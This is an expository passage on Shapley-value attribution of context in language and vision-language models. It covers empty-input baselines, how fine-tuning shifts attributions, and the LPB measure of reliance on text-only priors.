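The empty score needs particular care with language models, because removing all the documents does not remove what the model learned in training. Suppose a user asks whether a function exists in an old version of a programming library and supplies the manual. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.97 without the manual and 0.99 with it, the contributions of the manual's sentences must add up to 0.02. They explain only that increase and leave the original 0.97 unexplained. Software that converts contributions to percentages would hide how small they are, since a sentence with "80% of the credit" would have a contribution of only 0.016.

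The "empty" input also differs between studies. ContextCite removes the documents but keeps the question. Naudot and colleagues start from an empty text, so the question itself can be assigned a contribution.

To test how prior knowledge affects explanations, Trinh and colleagues trained models further on a collection of cybersecurity texts and compared the explanations before and after. Each of their 1,987 multiple-choice questions came with six passages, three from the training texts and three from texts the models had not seen. After the training, the contributions computed by ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM moved towards lower values. Those computed by TokenShapley, which uses the model's internal states instead of its output probabilities, changed only slightly.

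The rankings of the passages changed as well. Agreement between the rankings before and after training ranged from 0.34 to 0.56, depending on the model and method, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the top places. Two random orders of six passages would score about 0.32, so the lowest agreement was barely above chance. Sampling noise may explain part of the change, because it can easily reorder passages with small contributions.

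Trinh and colleagues then adapted the methods to sort passages into those the model had learned from and those that were new to it. The best accuracy was 52%, compared with 50% for guessing. But this test used only questions that the trained model could answer without any passages. For such questions, removing a passage may hardly matter, whether or not the model had learned from it, so the methods may have had little to detect.

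They conclude that the explanations are unfaithful when the context repeats what the model has learned. That is too harsh if contributions are meant to measure what the context added, since a contribution near zero is then correct. The objection is fair when contributions are used as citations, because a passage that fully supports an answer can get no credit. A tool that shows sources to users therefore needs a separate check of which passages support the answer. It should also report the probability of the answer without any documents.

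### Questions and images

The same problem arises in models that answer questions about pictures. Asked about the colour of a banana that someone has painted blue, a model may answer "yellow" because bananas usually are. Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, use Shapley values to measure this tendency. The features are the tokens of the question and patches of the image, and the score is

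v(S) = KL(p_text, p_none) − KL(p_text, p_S).

Here p_text is the model's distribution over the possible answers given only the text, p_none is the distribution with the question and image masked, and p_S is the distribution with the features in S. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the second distribution is from the first. The score is positive if S moves the model closer to its text-only answer and negative if S moves it further away.

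Suppose the text alone gives "yellow" a probability of 0.9, masking everything gives 0.5, and the complete input gives 0.2. The question alone then scores about 0.37, and the complete input scores −0.78, which is also the sum of the contributions. The sum is negative even though the model answered correctly, because the contributions measure the pull towards the text-only answer. A positive contribution from a word in the question therefore doesn't mean that the word helped the model answer correctly, and the contributions don't show how much of the correct answer is due to the question.

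Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues combine the average contribution of the question tokens with that of the image patches into one number, LPB (language prior bias), which is high when the text moves the model towards its text-only answer and the image does not move it away. Computing the contributions using KernelSHAP with 1,500 coalitions took 23 seconds per question, so they trained a small network, Seq2SHAP, to predict them from the model's internal states in 0.13 seconds. Its LPB values had a correlation of about 0.99 with KernelSHAP's on two datasets. This is good evidence that Seq2SHAP estimates LPB accurately, but weaker evidence that it is accurate for single tokens, because their errors can cancel in the averages.

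VLind-Bench-LP is a set of true-or-false questions about images that contradict common sense. Across nine models, accuracy on it fell from 96% in the tenth of cases with the lowest LPB to 15% in the tenth with the highest. This is partly due to the benchmark's design, because when common sense gives the wrong answer and there are only two options, a model that stays close to its text-only answer will usually be wrong. LPB was less useful for identifying wrong answers on more ordinary images. On VLind-Bench-LP, a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher LPB than a randomly chosen right one about 84% of the time. For one of the models, Qwen3-VL-8B, this was true only 63% and 64% of the time on two more general datasets.

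Training eight of the models to lower their LPB raised accuracy by an average of 4.5 percentage points over the same training without LPB. The training questions came from a different dataset, but the test was again VLind-Bench-LP, where moving away from the text-only answer is usually correct. Text is enough to answer a question such as which colour people associate with stop signs, so a high LPB there does not indicate a mistake.
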